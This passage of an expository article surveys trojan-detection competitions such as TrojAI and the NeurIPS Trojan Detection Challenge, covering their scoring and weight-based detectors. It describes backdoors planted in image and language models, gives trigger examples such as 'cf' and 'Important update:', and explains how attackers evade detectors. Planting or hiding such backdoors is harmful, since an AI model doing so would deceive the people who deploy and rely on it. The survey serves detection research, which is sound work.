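# Winning methods in trojan detection competitions

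## What the competitions asked and how they were scored

Trojan detection is the task of deciding whether a trained neural network contains a hidden behaviour that someone planted in it. This behaviour, called a trojan or backdoor, stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The label or text that the model then produces is the target. A clean model does the same job but has no trojan. Since 2020, a US government programme and a series of academic contests have trained thousands of clean and trojaned models and ranked programs by how well they tell the two apart.

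In the simplest example, from *Trojan Detection Evaluation* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs to a road-sign classifier's training data, each with a yellow square on it and labelled as a speed limit sign. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. The yellow square is called the trigger, and "speed limit sign" is the target.

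Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a counterpart in text. They fine-tuned language models so that, whenever a fixed word or phrase appeared in the prompt, the model answered the question correctly and then went on to advertise a made-up product. The word or phrase is the trigger, and the advertising is the target. The models even wrote advertisements that suited the question and were not in the fine-tuning data.

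Ordinary testing misses both trojans because the test data do not contain the trigger. A company that downloads or buys a model usually cannot inspect its training data. The competitions reproduced this situation by giving the detector little more than the finished model.

Triggers can be more complex than a yellow square. The image models in the government programme had up to four triggers each, some of them coloured polygons and others Instagram-style filters over the whole picture. A global trigger works on inputs of any class, a class-conditional trigger works on only one class, and other triggers work only in one part of the image or only in one colour. To teach a model these conditions, Reese and colleagues also put triggers on the wrong classes during training but kept the correct labels, so that the model learned to ignore the triggers on those classes. Outside classification, the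 target can be an action or an omission, such as a trojaned game-playing agent walking into lava or a trojaned object detector failing to report a zebra with a patch on it.

Trojans are not clearly distinct from ordinary flaws. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two signs can look as if it has a trojan, and so can a sound network given an adversarial example, an input optimised after training to cause a mistake. Reese and colleagues tried to keep these cases apart by training accurate models that resist adversarial examples, but false positives remained a problem throughout, and teams had to build filters to remove them.

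### The contests

In most of the contests, the organisers train a collection of networks, plant trojans in about half, and release some of them with labels. Each team builds a detector, a program that takes a model and returns a probability or score for whether it is trojaned. The organisers then score the detector on models whose labels they have withheld.

TrojAI is the largest of these efforts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019, began it in 2020 and published the final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026. NIST ran the tests. The programme produced 19,264 models for its rounds, about half of them trojaned. The models ranged from malware classifiers with a few layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

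Each TrojAI round had its own task, architectures, triggers and hidden test models. NIST typically divided a round's models into three sets. It published the training set and kept the test set on its own servers, where a team could submit a detector about every twelve hours. It also kept a holdout set to catch teams that had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Teams submitted the detector itself as a software container, and NIST ran it on the test models, so nobody could study those models by hand. The detector had no internet connection and a time limit per model, which was ten minutes in round 13, according to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, and thirty in round 19, according to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*.

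The table lists the numbered rounds, with the number of labelled models that teams could learn from.

| Round | Date | Domain | Task | Training models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | Images | Traffic-sign classification | 1,000 |
| 2 | August 2020 | Images | Traffic-sign classification | 1,104 |
| 3 | December 2020 | Images | Traffic-sign classification | 1,008 |
| 4 | February 2021 | Images | Traffic-sign classification | 1,007 |
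| 5 | March 2021 | Text | Sentiment classification | 1,656 |
| 6 | April 2021 | Text | Sentiment classification | 48 |
| 7 | May 2021 | Text | Named-entity recognition (finding names in text) | 192 |
| 8 | September 2021 | Text | Question answering from a passage | 120 |
| 9 | January 2022 | Text | Mix of the three text tasks above | 210 |
| 10 | July 2022 | Images | Object detection | 144 |
| 11 | September 2022 | Images | Traffic-sign classification | 288 |
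| 12 | December 2022 | Security | PDF malware detection | 120 |
| 13 | February 2023 | Images | Object detection | 121 |
| 14 | July 2023 | Reinforcement learning | Crossing a grid with a line of lava | 238 |
| 15 | August 2023 | Text | Question answering from a passage | 120 |
| 16 | August 2023 | Reinforcement learning | Crossing a grid with scattered lava | 222 |
| 17 | November 2023 | Security | Android malware detection | 120 |
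| 18 | February 2024 | Security | Botnet traffic detection | 48 |
| 19 | April 2024 | Language models | Next-word prediction | 2 |

The rounds follow the order in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*. The model counts come from Reese and colleagues, except in round 19, where they give twelve training models and NIST's page gives two. They also date round 10 to August 2022. Round 9 is officially named "nlp-summary", but the models in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record for that round do not summarise anything. After round 18, NIST repeated the botnet task with randomised network addresses, and from mid-2024 it added rounds that have names but no numbers. In some of those, teams had to remove trojans rather than find them.

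NIST released fewer training models over time (last column of the table), from about a thousand in round 4 to two in round 19, to push teams towards methods that did not depend on a large labelled collection. Majurski (2023) told participants in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that round 16 was starting with a single example model and that more would follow in stages. Both training models in round 19 were trojaned, and NIST pointed teams to a public model library for clean ones.

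The Trojan Detection Challenge at the NeurIPS 2022 machine-learning conference focused on trojans designed to evade detection. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, fine-tuned trojans into clean networks, with a penalty that kept the result similar to a clean network. They also trained each trojaned network to react only to its exact trigger. The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, split equally into training, validation and test sets. The networks classified handwritten digits, everyday objects or traffic signs. Half the trojans used a small patch of random black and white pixels as the trigger, and half used a random pattern blended over the whole image. Each trigger made its network assign the same fixed label to any input.

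Entrants in that track could use the public image collections but could not train extra networks, which kept teams with more computing power from gaining an advantage. They uploaded predictions rather than software, so a person could in principle inspect the hidden networks before answering, which TrojAI's setup did not allow. The rules in *Tracks* allowed five submissions in total on the test set. The track ran from July to November 2022 and carried a $50,000 reward, according to *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), its listing on the host platform, CodaLab.

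In other tracks of the same challenge, entrants had to identify the target label of a trojaned network, or the position and shape of its trigger patch. In the evasive track, they instead built 200 trojaned digit classifiers and tried to lower the score of the organisers' detectors. Those tracks led to a final round with 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them trojaned, and no training data. Under the rules, entrants were to reuse their existing detectors without modification, and the trojans were to be made with the winning evasive method. Mazeika and colleagues ended up using the runner-up's method, from a team called NJUST.

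The contests began to cover large language models in 2023. The Trojan Detection Challenge returned that year with two tracks. In the trojan track, entrants tried to recover planted triggers from a language model. In the red-teaming track, they wrote prompts to elicit specified behaviours from a model. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists a $30,000 reward for the red-teaming track. TrojAI followed in April 2024 with round 19, which used models built on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Half of the models had all their weights fine-tuned, and the other half had LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the original ones. Each trigger was a word or phrase that made the model reply with a set output. Another TrojAI round in October 2024 used models tuned to follow instructions, with 11 models for training and 136 for testing.

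### Two ways to score a detector

Both competitions eventually ranked detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so a detector whose scores all fell between 0.50 and 0.51 could still reach 1.0.

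TrojAI began with a stricter measure, cross-entropy, which looks at the probabilities themselves. Let *p* be the detector's probability that a model is trojaned, and let *y* be 1 if the model really is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The penalty for that model is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. The cross-entropy is the average penalty over all the test models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets ln 2, or 0.69.

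Suppose a detector assigns a trojan probability of 0.74 to every trojaned model and 0.26 to every clean one. Every trojaned model then scores above every clean one, so the AUROC is 1.0. The cross-entropy is still −ln 0.74, or 0.30, even though the detector has made no mistakes. A detector from Purdue University had a similar result in round 19, with an AUROC of 1.00 and a cross-entropy of 0.32.

Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence far more than underconfidence. A detector might be right about 90 models in 100 but always give its answer a probability of 0.999. Each of its ten errors then incurs a penalty of 6.9, and its average cross-entropy is 0.69, about the same as if it had answered 0.5 every time. Clipping its probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.95 lowers the cross-entropy to just under 0.346 without changing which models it gets right.

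According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a detector passed round 1 if its cross-entropy was below 0.3465, half of what it would score by giving every model a 50% chance of being trojaned. Five submissions passed on the test set. On the holdout models, two of the five missed the threshold, with cross-entropies of 0.40 and 0.41, although their AUROCs were still close to 0.90. With only 100 holdout models, the 95% confidence intervals were roughly 0.1 either way, so the order of teams with neighbouring scores means little.

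According to Reese and colleagues, NIST changed its primary metric to AUROC because the early detectors were poorly calibrated. They were often on the right side of 0.5, but their probabilities did not match how often they were right. Teams learned to clip their probabilities, and spent considerable time adjusting them when they could have been improving detection. NIST chose AUROC to reward the separation of trojaned from clean models.

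The switch to AUROC makes the results less useful to a buyer who has one suspicious model and needs to know what detector score should cause alarm, because AUROC doesn't set a threshold. AUROC is also coarse when the test set is small. Round 19 had twelve test models. An even split of six trojaned and six clean gives 36 pairs to rank, so one pair in the wrong order lowers the AUROC by almost 0.03.

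For the early TrojAI leaderboards, the main table in NIST's *Results* showed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, so each entry is the best of however many attempts the team made. NIST warned on the same page that a score measures performance on that round's dataset and does not indicate how good a detector is in general.

### The teams and their methods

IARPA paid a group of research teams, the "performers", to compete in TrojAI, and NIST also opened the leaderboard to outsiders. Recurring teams include Xiangyu Zhang's group at Purdue, which worked with colleagues at Rutgers University and later at the University of Massachusetts, and a group at Indiana University Bloomington that included XiaoFeng Wang and Haixu Tang. Both entered alongside Peraton Labs, formerly Perspecta Labs, so early leaderboards have entries such as "Perspecta-PurdueRutgers" and "Perspecta-IUB". SRI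 International, a research institute in California, had partners at Boston University and Stony Brook University and appears as "TrinitySRITrojAI". The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley specialised in analysing model weights. Another team included the chip designer Arm and the University of California, San Diego.

Some of these people also competed at NeurIPS 2022. The PurdueRutgers team came second in both tracks on identifying a trojan's target and trigger. In the final round, the IUB team shared first place with Di Tang, whom Reese and colleagues list among TrojAI's Indiana researchers. Agreement between the two competitions about what works is therefore weaker evidence than if unconnected teams had reached it separately. But newcomers from Exness, an online trading company, won the NeurIPS detection track.

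The performers also wrote the method chapters of TrojAI's final report, with each team describing its own systems. NIST's servers produced the official leaderboard scores, but the explanations of why a method worked, and many of the comparisons with rival methods, come from the team that built it. The evaluation teams at NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute wrote a separate chapter about their own tests of the submitted detectors.

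The detectors fall into a few families. Some use a meta-classifier, a classifier whose training examples are whole models labelled clean or trojaned. Its inputs can be weight features, which are computed from a model's parameters alone without running it, or query features, which come from the model's responses to chosen inputs. Other detectors use trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger. The detector can then score the pattern by its attack success rate, the share of inputs on which it produces the target, or by an anomaly score, which measures how far one candidate trigger or label stands out from the others in the same model. Some teams combine several of these methods in one detector.

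## Classifiers trained on a model's weights

When an attacker trains a network to react to a trigger, the training changes the network's weights, which the defender receives. Weight-based detectors look for traces of this change. They never run the model, so they don't need sample inputs or a guess about what the trigger looks like, and a team can use much the same code on a malware classifier and a game-playing agent. Most of these detectors are meta-classifiers trained on weight features.

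### Why the size of the weights is not enough

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of a model's weights did not distinguish trojaned from clean image classifiers in TrojAI's round 11. Trojaned models might be expected to have larger weights, since a small patch must cause a large change in the output. Huster, Lin and colleagues measured size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer, and averaged it over each model's layers. The averages for clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a detector using them was right half the time, no better than chance.

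Huster and colleagues then used the separate norm of every weight tensor (a block of weights, such as all the filters in one layer) instead of the average. They gave these norms to a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. It correctly classified 64% of the models it had not seen. The norms therefore carry some information about trojans, but it lies in their pattern across the layers. For example, planting a trojan might tend to slightly increase the norm of one late layer and slightly decrease the norm of one early layer. These changes would cancel out in the average, but a decision tree that checks both layers could still use them. Huster and colleagues did not work out the real pattern, and they admitted that they had no strong justification for expecting these features to work.

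### Statistics of each layer

The ICSI team in TrojAI used the same approach with many more statistics, which Reese and colleagues list. Some describe the distribution of a layer's weights: the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, skewness (whether the distribution leans to one side) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). Others use the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which are the amounts by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions.

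One feature of this second kind is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A layer with singular values of 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 16/4, or 4, because it stretches its input equally in four directions. A layer with singular values of 4, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 19/16, or about 1.2, because it stretches its input much more in one direction than in the others. A trojan could lower a layer's stable rank if the network carried the trigger's signal along a single direction.

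The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional block, so ICSI had to flatten them into a matrix before computing singular values. The singular values depend on how the weights are flattened, but simple statistics such as the mean do not. ICSI computed its features either for a whole layer or separately for each channel, such as the red, green and blue channels of an image. Channel features can reveal a change that disappears in the statistics for the whole layer, but there are many more of them. ICSI then trained either a random forest or a gradient boosting classifier on the features. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

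ICSI reported results for rounds 12 to 18. The AUROC was 0.99 for PDF malware, Android malware and the first round of agents crossing lava, and 0.95 for question answering and the second lava round. Scanning all the models in one of these rounds took 10 to 50 minutes. Round 13, in which the test models differed from the training models, was much harder.

The method also did poorly in round 18, on botnet traffic, with an AUROC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97. Assigning every model a probability of 0.5 would have given a better cross-entropy of 0.69, so ICSI's detector ranked the models better than chance but sometimes gave the wrong answer a high probability. The poor result may be partly because round 18 had only 48 training models, compared with 120 in each of the other two malware and botnet rounds.

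ICSI also varied model size while keeping the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, and detection got worse as the models got larger. The team's explanation is that a trojan requires large changes to a few weights in a small network but can be spread over many tiny changes in a large one. For the same reason, trojans should be easier to detect in models whose ordinary task is harder, because that task leaves less spare capacity over which to spread the changes.

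Reese and colleagues caution that other factors change with network size. A larger network yields more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid fitting noise. Networks of different sizes may also have different architectures, and trojans may be easier to detect in some architectures.

### The winners at NeurIPS 2022

Layer statistics also played a large part in the winning entry in the detection track of the NeurIPS 2022 challenge. Mazeika and colleagues give these results for the test set:

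| Entry | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exness | 0.9998 |
| QCRI | 0.9996 |
| HRI | 0.995 |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 0.737 |
| MNTD (baseline) | 0.634 |
| ABS (baseline) | 0.629 |

The 1,000 test networks formed about 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, and Exness ranked the clean network as more likely to be trojaned in only about 50 of them. The organisers ran well-known detectors as baselines. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, MNTD is a meta-classifier trained on query features, and ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether any forces a particular output.

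Exness computed simple summary statistics for the parameters in each layer, joined them into one list per network, and trained simple regression models on the lists. This reduced millions of weights to a few numbers per layer, which matters when each image collection has only about 250 labelled networks. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the method worked well on the networks for handwritten digits and on both sets of networks for everyday objects, but they do not say this of the traffic-sign networks, which were vision transformers. Exness also used trigger inversion, and most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network, so the score of 0.9998 may not be due to layer statistics alone.

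The organisers' penalty for differing from clean networks weakened the baseline detectors but did not remove the traces that Exness found. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that if a trojan evades existing detectors, that is no strong assurance that it will evade new ones.

The winning team were three Exness employees who had one working day a week for the contest. One of them, Pavel Pleskov, says in Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) that they developed three different solutions between July and November. The first put them ahead on the leaderboard, and they produced each of the other two after rivals had begun to catch up.

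A detector that reads model files can also succeed for reasons unrelated to trojans. In July 2022, a participant found a loophole in the detection track's validation networks. In response, *Addition to the competition rules* (mmazeika, 2022) banned features that were clearly loopholes, such as a counter in some layers that records how many batches the layer has processed in training. This counter could reveal the extra fine-tuning that the trojaned networks had gone through. The new rule still allowed any feature derived from the trained parameters, so a classifier could legitimately detect the extra fine-tuning if it left detectable traces in the weights.

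The Indiana group used classifiers originally designed for time series, such as recordings of a heartbeat. In TrojAI, according to Reese and colleagues, the group first computed four basic statistics and two histograms for each weight tensor, one histogram of the weights and one of their absolute values. For convolutional layers it added the largest singular values. It then gave the results to one of several classifiers. One of these, InceptionTime, slides filters of several lengths along a sequence to learn both abrupt and gradual patterns. Another, ROCKET, is very fast because it uses untrained random filters and fits only a simple linear classifier to their output. At NeurIPS the group ran a deep time-series classifier directly on the parameters and shared first place in the final round with this method.

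The Indiana researchers acknowledge that this kind of classifier has drawbacks. It needs a large and varied collection of clean and trojaned models for training, and an attacker who knows the features can try to alter the weights to avoid detection. The classifier also returns only a probability, so a defender can't use it to demonstrate the trojan to a sceptical supplier, as they could with a reconstructed trigger.

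### An outlier in the final layer

The classifiers described so far learn that trojaned weights differ from clean ones, but they don't explain why they should. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021), from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), starts from an explanation and derives a test that needs no labelled models. The test examines only a network's final layer.

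The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of features, *z*. In most common architectures the last step before the final layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature is negative. The final layer then has one row of weights, *W*ᵢ, for each class *i*. The network multiplies each feature by the corresponding weight and adds up the results to get the score for that class, and it converts the scores into probabilities. After seeing one training picture, the training procedure updates each row as follows:

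*W*ᵢ ← *W*ᵢ + η(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)*z*

Here η is a small positive step size, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the picture's label is class *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability the network gave class *i*. The bracket is positive if the label is *i*, so the update adds a fraction of the picture's features to the row, and negative for any other label, so the update subtracts a fraction of them. For example, pictures labelled as stop signs increase the weights in the row for stop signs, and all other pictures reduce them.

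To make a trigger work on every class, an attacker adds it to pictures of many classes and labels them all as the target. A stop sign with a yellow square on it still has most of the features of a stop sign, plus a change caused by the square. The target's row therefore gains weight from the features of stop signs, and likewise from those of every other class. Since no feature is negative, the average weight in the target's row should end up higher than in the other rows.

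To find such a row, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q test, a standard test for one outlier in a small sample. They averaged the weights in each row and computed

*Q* = (largest average − second-largest average) / (largest average − smallest average).

Suppose a classifier with eight classes has row averages of −0.012, −0.011, −0.010, −0.009, −0.009, −0.008, −0.006 and 0.004. The gap between the two highest averages is 0.010 and the whole range is 0.016, so *Q* is about 0.63. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. The test would flag this model, with the last class as the likely target.

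Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 trojaned and 502 clean models from TrojAI's round 2. With a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2% of the models with a coloured polygon as the trigger and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse on triggers that apply an Instagram-style filter. For those, the paper's text reports 2% missed and 9% false alarms, but its table of error rates gives 16% missed with the same false alarm rate. A filter changes the whole image, so the argument that the original features survive is weaker than for a small patch.

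The signal was stronger when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data. It also appeared in an experiment on German traffic signs, where the test separated 40 trojaned networks from 20 clean ones without a mistake. Some signs had about ten times as many training pictures as others, but the target's row was still an outlier when Fields and colleagues chose one of the rarest signs as the target.

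The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The attackers had started from a trained network and retrained only part of it. The weights in the target's row did increase, but they had started unusually low, and the increase was too small to make the row an outlier. The reasoning also depends on the trigger working on every class. If a trigger works only on stop signs, the target's row gains the features of just one extra class, so there is less reason to expect an outlier.

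An attacker who knows about the test can also evade it. Fields and colleagues trained traffic-sign networks with an added penalty on the gap between the target's row and the rest, and the outlier disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. They present these drops as a real drawback for the attacker, but a defender would notice the lower accuracy only by knowing what accuracy to expect. The penalty also moved many of the weights in the target's row to the same small negative value, a new trace that someone looking for it could easily see.

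A team with enough labelled models can use them to set the threshold instead of using Dixon's published values. Reese and colleagues recommend this where possible, because the natural spread of the final-layer weights varies between architectures and datasets.

### Networks whose hidden units come in a different order

The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, which is a problem for classifiers that look at individual weights throughout a network, but not for those that use summary statistics. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves many weights to different places in the file without changing the function the network computes. Similar units usually end up in different positions in two networks that start from different random weights, and an attacker could also shuffle the units on purpose.

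Singular values are popular features partly because they do not change when the rows or columns of a matrix are reordered. SRI International's team wanted to learn other features with this property instead of choosing them by hand, so it built a neural network that takes weights as input and is guaranteed to give the same output however their rows and columns are ordered.

The idea is easiest to see for a function *f* of three numbers, *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Up to second order, a general function of this kind has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the numbers themselves and nine for their products in pairs. If *f* must not depend on the order, the three coefficients for the individual numbers have to be equal. So do the three coefficients for the squares, and so do the six for products of two different numbers. That leaves four free coefficients, and the function becomes

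*f* = *a* + *b*(*x*₀ + *x*₁ + *x*₂) + *c*(*x*₀² + *x*₁² + *x*₂²) + *d*(*x*₀ + *x*₁ + *x*₂)².

Even for a thousand numbers, there are still only four coefficients, whereas an unrestricted function would need about a million. Having fewer coefficients means that the detector needs less computing power and is less able to memorise its training models. SRI extended the argument to matrices, whose rows and columns can each be reordered, and built layers from sums and products of this kind. Stacking these layers produced a network that could learn complicated patterns while still ignoring the order of the rows and columns.

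For each layer, the usual version of SRI's classifier took a 100-bin histogram of the weights and another of the eigenvalues, rather than the raw weights. It also ignored the order of the layers, in the hope that it would work on architectures it had never seen. The results were mixed, with an AUROC of 0.98 in round 14 (the first lava round), but 0.88 in round 10 (object detection), 0.77 in round 9 (text), 0.68 in round 11 (traffic signs) and 0.67 in round 12 (PDF malware).

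SRI tried raw weight matrices only in round 12, whose models have a few small layers. Ten layers with a million weights each would have needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card has. The AUROC rose from 0.67 with histograms to 0.80 with raw weights, which suggests that the histograms had discarded useful information. ICSI's hand-picked statistics reached 0.99 on the same round, so SRI's more general method had no practical advantage. SRI suspects that the order of the layers matters and that ignoring it was a mistake.

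The team did better with gradients, which show how changing each weight would alter the model's output on a given input. It computed them on inputs containing triggers and fed histograms of them to a similar network. This gave an AUROC of 0.90 in round 11 and 0.91 in round 12. However, this version requires running the model on triggered inputs, so it loses the main convenience of weight features.

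### Logistic regression on the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues, most of them at Peraton Labs, asked a simpler question: can a straight cut separate clean models from trojaned ones if every single weight is a feature? They write all of a model's weights out in one long list, *T*, and use logistic regression to estimate the probability that the model has a trojan:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*T* + *b*))

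The classifier multiplies each of the model's weights by a coefficient in *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy on the labelled models. Each position in the list of weights must mean the same thing in every model, so the method needs a separate classifier for each architecture.

A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, but a round has at most a few hundred labelled models, so the researchers first reduce the number of tensors. They train a small logistic regression on each tensor alone, test it on held-out models, and keep the 25 tensors with the best average AUROC. Without this step, large tensors would dominate even if smaller ones were more informative. A language model may have 20 million weights in the table that represents its vocabulary and only 64 in a normalisation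 layer.

They then choose individual weights within those tensors. For each weight, they rank all the labelled models by the value of that weight alone and compute the AUROC of the ranking. An AUROC of 0.9 means the weight tends to be higher in trojaned models, and 0.1 means it tends to be lower, so both are useful. An AUROC of 0.5 means the weight separates trojaned models from clean ones no better than chance. They keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5.

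Weights can easily look informative by chance. With 20 trojaned and 20 clean models, a tensor of 20 million weights unrelated to trojans will still contain about 60 with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The researchers choose tensors by their performance on held-out models, so they are unlikely to choose a tensor like this one. They also penalise large coefficients in the final classifier. To set the penalty's strength, they train the classifier 30 times, each time holding out a random tenth of the models, and pick the strength that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out models.

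Two further steps make the weights easier to compare. Normalisation divides each tensor by its standard deviation, which removes differences in overall scale. In rounds where NIST fine-tuned all the models of one architecture from the same pre-trained model, the researchers also subtract the weights of that reference model, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. If a weight is 0.500 in the reference model, 0.502 in a clean model and 0.506 in a trojaned one, the subtraction leaves 0.002 and 0.006.

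Subtraction alone shifts all the models by the same amount, so it cannot make inseparable models separable. But it helped when combined with normalisation. Removing the subtraction step lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. It made no difference in the two lava rounds, whose models had started from random weights and had no common reference model.

For networks that start from random weights, the order of the hidden units is again a problem. Huster and colleagues' solution is to sort each tensor. Consider a layer with two inputs and three hidden units, whose incoming weights are

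(0.2, −0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.4).

A second network has the same three units in a different order:

(−0.3, 0.4), (0.2, −0.5) and (0.9, 0.1).

Written out as lists, the layers look different. The first begins 0.2, −0.5, 0.9 and the second begins −0.3, 0.4, 0.2, so a classifier that compares them position by position will find no match. Sorted from smallest to largest, both become

−0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9.

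The sixth position now always holds the layer's largest weight, so the classifier can learn what that position means. Sorting loses some information, such as the fact that 0.2 and −0.5 belonged to the same unit. But it keeps far more than the statistics that ICSI used, since the minimum, median and maximum are just three positions in the sorted list. Huster and colleagues tried more elaborate ways of handling the order, including singular vectors and matching units across networks, but none reliably beat sorting. Sorting helped greatly with networks trained from random weights but usually hurt slightly with those fine-tuned from a reference model, so the standard version of the detector leaves it out.

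The table compares the three TrojAI teams that trained classifiers on weights. Each entry gives the AUROC followed by the cross-entropy. The last column shows the linear method's best competitor on the leaderboard when Huster and colleagues wrote their paper. The SRI entry for round 12 is for the version that used raw weights.

| Round | ICSI statistics | SRI network | Peraton linear method | Best rival to the linear method |
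|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, text | – | 0.77 / 0.47 | – | – |
| 10, object detection | – | 0.88 / 0.45 | 0.96 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.17 |
| 11, traffic signs | – | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.96 / 0.29 |
| 12, PDF malware | 0.99 / 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.55 | – | – |
| 14, lava | 0.99 / 0.09 | 0.98 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 / 0.09 | – | 0.97 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.34 |
| 16, scattered lava | 0.95 / 0.23 | – | 0.89 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.06 |
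| 17, Android malware | 0.99 / 0.11 | – | – | – |
| 18, botnet traffic | 0.72 / 0.97 | – | – | – |

The linear method matched or beat every rival's AUROC in rounds 10, 11 and 14 and came close in round 15. It failed in round 13. In round 16 it did clearly worse than both the best rival and ICSI's statistics, and its cross-entropy was no better than guessing.

The rivals had generally tailored their detectors to each round, whereas Huster and colleagues used the same procedure every time but trained a new classifier on each round's labelled models. They compared results only on rounds with at least 40 training models per architecture, which suits a method that depends on labelled examples.

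Huster and colleagues tried round 9 separately. It had nine combinations of task and architecture, which left only about 23 training models for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After NIST released that round's test models, they added these to the training data, and the nine classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.77 on the holdout models. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, the method did better on the less complex architectures, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. This fits ICSI's view that spare capacity makes a trojan easier to hide. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers defend against trojans by using models no larger than the task requires, though this defence is untested.

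### Adapters for language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models and gets much worse on large, complex ones. If so, large language models should be the hardest case. Round 19 also provided only two training models, both trojaned, so a meta-classifier had almost nothing to learn from.

LoRA adapters are a more promising target. An adapter contains only the change that fine-tuning makes to the original model, so the defender doesn't need to subtract a reference model's weights to isolate it. The change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices and typically has only about 16 nonzero singular values.

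*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five statistics for each of four such matrices in one layer of a language model. The matrices belong to the attention mechanism, which controls how the model combines information from different words. Three of the statistics are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm and the kurtosis of the entries. The other two measure how far one direction dominates. They are the largest singular value's share of the sum of the singular values, and the entropy of all the shares, which is low when one direction dominates. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a largest share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while values of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09. The researchers expected trojaned adapters to look more like the first case, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a fixed response needs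 few directions.

They trained a logistic regression on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters. For each base model, the AUROC was 1.00 on 50 new clean and 50 new trojaned adapters.

The test was fairly easy, however. The new trojaned adapters used the same two types of trigger as the training set, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with the same proportions of poisoned data. Each base model also had its own classifier, and the attackers were not trying to evade it. The result shows that known kinds of trojan leave a clear mark on an adapter, but a new kind might leave a different mark.

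The Frobenius norm was again of little use by itself. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues ranked the adapters by one statistic at a time, the norm had the lowest average AUROC of the five statistics, between 0.57 and 0.61 for the three base models. Kurtosis alone reached 0.98 for Llama, but no single statistic was best for all three models.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the opposite for adapters to a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Simple statistics of the norms across the model's 196 adapted matrices perfectly separated the trojaned adapters from the clean ones. The choice of clean adapters may explain the difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters from eight datasets, including mathematics problems, computer code and film reviews, and different tasks may well change the weights by different amounts.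 If all the clean adapters instead came from similar training runs, even a small increase in the norm would stand out. A detector that relied on that increase could then wrongly flag a clean adapter trained for an unfamiliar task.

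## Classifiers trained on a model's responses

A classifier that uses only a model's outputs avoids the ordering problem that complicates weight features, because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the outputs. It can also compare models with different architectures, as long as they take the same inputs and give the same kind of output. Choosing the inputs is difficult because a trojaned model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and the trigger is unknown.

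### Learning the queries

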